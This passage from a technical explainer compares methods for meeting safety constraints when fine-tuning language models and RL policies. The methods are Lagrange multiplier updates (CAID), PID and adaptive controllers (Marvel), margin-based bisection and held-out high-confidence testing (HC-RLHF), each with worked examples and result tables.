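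The extra sampling and scoring takes about 150 minutes, raising the total from 3.5 to about 6 hours per model. That is a modest increase for a 7-billion-parameter model, but each round would require far more compute for a large one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, with Alpaca-7B as the reference policy. The table shows the gains in average learned scores over the reference policy, with 95% intervals for safety.

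| Required safety gain | Safety, CAID | Safety, one-shot | Helpfulness, CAID | Helpfulness, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 0.35 (0.02 to 0.68) | 9.27 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 1.88 (1.53 to 2.22) | 9.27 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 5.76 (5.04 to 6.48) | 2.29 (1.94 to 2.63) | 9.77 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 6.15 (5.45 to 6.85) | 5.23 (4.87 to 5.60) | 8.85 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 7.14 (6.44 to 7.84) | 6.50 (6.10 to 6.89) | 8.63 | 6.93 |
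| 8 | 8.73 (8.06 to 9.40) | 9.29 (8.87 to 9.70) | 7.04 | 4.39 |
| 9 | 11.42 (10.97 to 11.87) | 9.57 (9.16 to 9.98) | 6.88 | 4.27 |

The one-shot models missed five of the seven requirements, and each time the whole interval lies below the requirement. CAID's average fell short only once, at 4, by an amount that could be due to chance. Its mean distance from the requirement was about 0.7 points, half that of the one-shot models. CAID's results for 3 and 4 are identical to three decimal places. They probably come from one model or a copying error, so the table has only six distinct CAID results.

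These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of updating λ, because the one-shot models did much worse than Huang and colleagues' models, which came close to their predicted gains with the same reference policy and score models. A shortage of samples can't easily explain the difference, since at limits like these it usually makes the policy too safe.

The helpfulness scores also suggest that the difference comes from training rather than λ. CAID's model for a requirement of 5 was more helpful than every one-shot model, even though those models covered a wide range of λ. It was also safer than the four one-shot models with requirements of 6 or less.

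Zhang and colleagues also tested CAID on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where they maximised helpfulness subject to separate requirements for harmlessness and humour. They trained one model for each of 14 pairs of requirements, but no one-shot models for comparison. Seven of the 14 models met both requirements on average. In total, the models missed nine of the 28 requirements, five by more than chance would explain. The largest shortfall was in humour, where a model gained 0.94 instead of the required 1.2.

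Some error is likely after only a few rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that with a constant step size η, the best λ found in a long run has a dual value within ηS²/2 + ε of the minimum. S² is an upper bound on the average squared size of the measured slope, and ε is the training error in each round. Smaller steps reduce the first term but not ε, and they require more rounds.

CAID also evaluates its models with the same scores it trains them on, so it can't detect errors in those scores. In the earlier example of the overrated refusal, the update would leave λ unchanged. As an outside check, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the two sets of models. It generally rated CAID's responses safer and more helpful, but such comparisons can't show whether a model met its limit.

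New human judgements can help when the policy shifts away from the original data. In the online version of PD-DPO, Wei and colleagues collect new preferences in every round and give the policy a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses. Their bounds on constraint violation don't require the original data to cover the final policy's responses, but the developer has to pay for new labels throughout training.

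### PID control of the multiplier

In control tasks, λ usually changes while the policy is still learning, which can make both oscillate. When the cost is above the limit, λ grows until the cost comes back down to the limit. By then λ is too high, so the cost falls well below the limit. λ then shrinks until the cost rises past the limit again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard update is what engineers call integral control, because λ is proportional to the sum of past violations. They add the two other terms of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a common design for devices such as thermostats. If C is the current average cost and b the limit, then

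λ = max(0, K_P · (C − b) + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, C − C_prev))

- **The proportional term** responds to the current excess. It raises λ as soon as the cost passes the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls.
- **The integral term** uses I, the running sum of C − b, which the controller keeps at or above zero. When the cost is steady at the limit the other terms are zero, so this one has to hold λ at the right value.
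- **The derivative term** responds to an increase since the previous measurement, C_prev. It can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit.

Suppose the limit is 20, the cost has just risen from 26 to 30, and I is 100. With K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, λ is 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.9. If the cost then drops to 20, λ falls at once to 1.0. With the integral term alone, λ would be 1.0 both times.

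Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on four simulated robot tasks and totaled the constraint violations during training. The proportional term reduced this total over a wide range of the integral gain K_I. Without the proportional term, a large K_I also controlled the cost, but the weight λ swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. In further tests, the derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the limit.

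*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car had to reach a goal, the mean cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 with the ordinary update, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID control and at least 64 with the ordinary update. The two papers used different learning algorithms, so the benefit may depend on the algorithm as well as the tuning.

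The right settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, the right values of λ and the gains K_P, K_I and K_D are also ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part. With this change, training was almost identical when they multiplied or divided the rewards by 10.

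### Marvel's adaptive controller

Marvel, the fine-tuning method of Chen and colleagues, adjusts the controller's gains during training. This is its answer to the multiplier mismatch, since a responsive controller doesn't need a good starting value of λ. The formula has the same three terms, with some changes to cope with noisy costs:

λ = max(0, K_P · ẽ + I + K_D · D)

The smoothed excess ẽ is a running average of C − b that gives recent measurements more weight. The integral I grows by K_I · (C − b) at each step and never falls below zero. D is the increase in smoothed cost over the last few steps, or zero if the cost has fallen.

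The gains then change according to C̄ and σ, the mean and standard deviation of recent smoothed costs:

K_P ← K_P · (1 + a · (C̄ − b) / C̄)

K_D ← K_D · (1 + a_D · σ / C̄)

K_I follows the same rule as K_P, with its own coefficient in place of a. Each gain must stay between 0.1 and 10 times its starting value.

With a limit of 20 and a = 0.1, an average cost of 40 raises K_P by 5% per step, while an average cost of 10 lowers it by 10%. The controller therefore relaxes faster than it tightens. K_D never falls, because σ is never negative. It rises while costs fluctuate and levels off when they settle.

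The table shows average costs over five random seeds, with a limit of 20. CPQ produced the offline policy unless the table names BEAR-Lag.

| Task | Offline cost | Cost after 20% of fine-tuning | Final cost | Offline reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 11 | 19.2 | 19.8 | 166 | 604 |
| BallRun | 3 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 262 | 307 |
| CarCircle | 14 | 18.8 | 19.5 | 265 | 341 |
| CarRun | 72 | 17.0 | 18.2 | 544 | 548 |
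| AntCircle | 39 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 4 | 5.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 19.2 | 20.0 | 113 | 1,545 |
| BallCircle (BEAR-Lag) | 19 | 19.2 | 15.2 | 394 | 552 |
| CarRun (BEAR-Lag) | 17 | 60.0 | 19.2 | 270 | 511 |

Every final average is within the limit, including those for the two offline policies that started far above it. But averages of 19.8 and 20.0 are so close to the limit of 20 that some individual policies probably exceeded it. In another test, which started from a better BallCircle policy, the average cost was 20.5 early on and 20.9 at the end. Chen and colleagues call this violation minor and say a few more updates would correct it.

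The last row shows the risk of violations during learning. The offline policy met the limit, but after 100 updates (300 simulated episodes), its average cost was three times the limit. A language-model developer can discard unsafe intermediate versions before anyone uses them, but a robot that learns in the real world does any damage while it is still learning.

Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of Marvel separately. With fixed PID gains, the average cost stayed near the limit, but individual measurements often went well above it. With the ordinary update instead of a PID controller, the cost took much longer to fall.

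Without Marvel's retraining of the critics, policies fine-tuned with the adaptive controller ended above the limit in four of the eight cases in the table, with average costs of 23, 24, 50 and 100. A controller can respond to a measured violation, but the policy still relies on its critics to choose safer actions.

Wu and colleagues also reduce oscillation by adding a penalty on the squared violation. This acts much like a proportional term, raising the effective λ in proportion to the current violation. They combine the penalty with their pessimistic cost estimate, which adds k standard deviations. In two example tasks, the combination with k = 0.5 led to far fewer violations during training than the pessimistic estimate alone did, even when the latter used k = 2.

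### Tightening the limit by the error radius

A margin replaces the limit b with a stricter one, b + τ. Latham and Moharrami set τ equal to ε₂, their upper bound on the error of any learned safety score. Their conservative algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute ε₂ from the human comparisons and raise the limit to b + ε₂.
2. If training for reward alone would meet the stricter limit, return that policy with λ = 0.
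3. Otherwise, check the policy that always gives the response with the highest learned safety score. If even this policy doesn't exceed the stricter limit, stop and return no policy.
4. Use the cautious policy from step 3 to compute an upper bound on λ.
5. Repeatedly halve the interval between zero and that bound, keeping the half whose upper end meets the stricter limit and whose lower end doesn't.
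6. Return the policy at the upper end.

The returned policy has an average learned score of at least b + ε₂. If the error bound holds, the policy's true average is at most ε₂ lower, so it meets the original limit of b. The developer chooses the probability that the bound holds, for example 95%.

In the three-response example with β = 1, suppose ε₂ is 0.1, so the limit rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The upper bound on λ is about 6.02. Halving the search interval five times lowers its upper end to 2.07, where the average learned score is 0.604. The margin lowers the objective (reward minus the KL penalty) from 0.30 to 0.10, which is a large reduction for protection against an error of 0.1.

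Allowing the algorithm to return nothing is useful when the scores are inaccurate. In the overrated-refusal example, one score is wrong by 0.6, so a valid ε₂ would be at least 0.6 and the stricter limit at least 1.1. No response scores above 1, so the algorithm returns nothing, which is correct because no policy in that example can truly reach the original limit of 0.5. The algorithm can also return nothing when a safe policy exists, but not if some policy truly exceeds the original limit by more than 2ε₂.

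This guarantee depends on the same strong assumptions as the earlier bound. It especially needs exact averages, because a noisy estimate near the limit could send the search into the wrong half of its range. Latham and Moharrami did not use this algorithm in their experiment on stored response pairs, where their formula for ε₂ would have given no useful margin.

### Testing a candidate on held-out data

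A developer can also train a policy by any method and then test it before release. Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019, build such a test into the learning procedure. The developer sets a limit δ, such as 10%, on the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe solution.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into two sets. It trains a candidate model on one set, then uses a cost model to score the candidate's responses to the other. If the average cost is below the limit with high confidence, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

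The test uses an upper confidence bound from Student's t-distribution:

upper bound = measured average + t · s / √m

Here m is the number of held-out responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t is about 1.28 for δ = 10% and a large m. The bound is exact if the measured average is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives an alternative bound that works for any distribution of costs within a known range R, with R · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) as the added term.

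Suppose the highest allowed average cost is 0, and a developer scores 4,000 held-out responses whose costs have a standard deviation of 10. The t-based margin is 1.28 × 10 / √4,000, or about 0.20, so the candidate passes if its measured average is −0.20 or lower. With 400 responses, the margin is 0.64. If costs can range from −50 to 50, the Hoeffding margin for 4,000 responses is 1.70, more than eight times the t-based margin for the same sample.

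A candidate whose true average is exactly −0.20 would pass this test only half the time, because its measured average is as likely to be above −0.20 as below. To pass 90% of the time, it needs a true average of about −0.41. HC-RLHF therefore adds a larger margin during training, equal to s multiplied by

4t / √B + 2t / √m

where B is the number of responses in a training batch. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. In this example, the second term adds 0.41, but with batches of 64 the first adds about 6.5. The model would then train for an average cost of about −6.9 to pass a test that requires −0.20.

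A training margin that large may explain why the candidates passed so easily. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 10%, every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the cost limit on a larger held-out dataset. If the trials were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above 9.5% with 95% confidence, but they weren't, because they all resampled the same data. Since the test never rejected a candidate, the experiment provides little evidence of how well the test detects unsafe ones.

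Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF under five limits on average cost, from 0 down to −12. They trained one model with each method for each limit. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. In GPT-4's comparisons of harmlessness on 100 test prompts, HC-RLHF's responses won 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's won 29%, with the rest tied.

The guarantee covers only the cost model's scores. HC-RLHF leaves out the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point of those scores, so its zero point is arbitrary, and an average cost below zero doesn't show that a model's responses are mostly safe.

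A developer could avoid both problems by having people label the held-out responses. If at most 5% of responses are allowed to be unsafe, the same t-based test with 1,000 labelled responses and δ = 10% would pass a model with up to 41 unsafe ones. The test would also work for a model trained once with an offline λ, since it doesn't depend on how the developer chose the weight.

The held-out prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts users send after release. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common after release and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. The model must also generate text with the same settings during testing as after release.

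Repeated testing weakens the guarantee too. If a developer tests ten unsafe candidates on separate sets of prompts, and each has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Returning no model can also be unsafe, because the developer may fall back on the reference policy, which could be worse than the rejected candidate.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies correct different failures, and they need different data.

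| | Updating λ | Conservative bisection | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong λ | Corrects it | Finds λ for a stricter limit | Rejects the policy if it is unsafe |
| Too few samples | Adds samples from the current policy | Allows for too few comparisons, but not for sampled averages | Widens the margin |
| Wrong scores | No help | Covers errors up to ε₂ | Helps only if people label the responses |
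| Changed prompts | Helps only with new prompts | No help | Helps only with new prompts |
| New data needed | Scored responses or simulator runs after every change | None, if the comparisons are good enough | Responses from the finished policy, with scores or labels |

For a language model, a reasonable combination is to compute λ offline for a slightly stricter limit, train once, and have people label a held-out sample of responses. If the labels show that the model misses the intended limit, comparing them with the safety model's scores can help to explain why. If the scores also miss the limit, the problem is in λ or the training, and another round of updating may be enough. If the scores meet the limit, changing λ is a poor remedy, and the developer should retrain the safety model first.

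If the prompts change after release, the developer needs new measurements, whichever remedy they used before. In the earlier example, a rise in hazardous prompts lowered an unchanged policy's average safety from 0.5 to 0.2. Scoring more responses to the old prompts would not reveal this drop, because their average would still be 0.5. About 100 accurately scored responses to recent prompts would be enough to detect a drop of that size, since their average would have a standard error of about 0.08. The developer could then recompute λ for the new mix and retrain.
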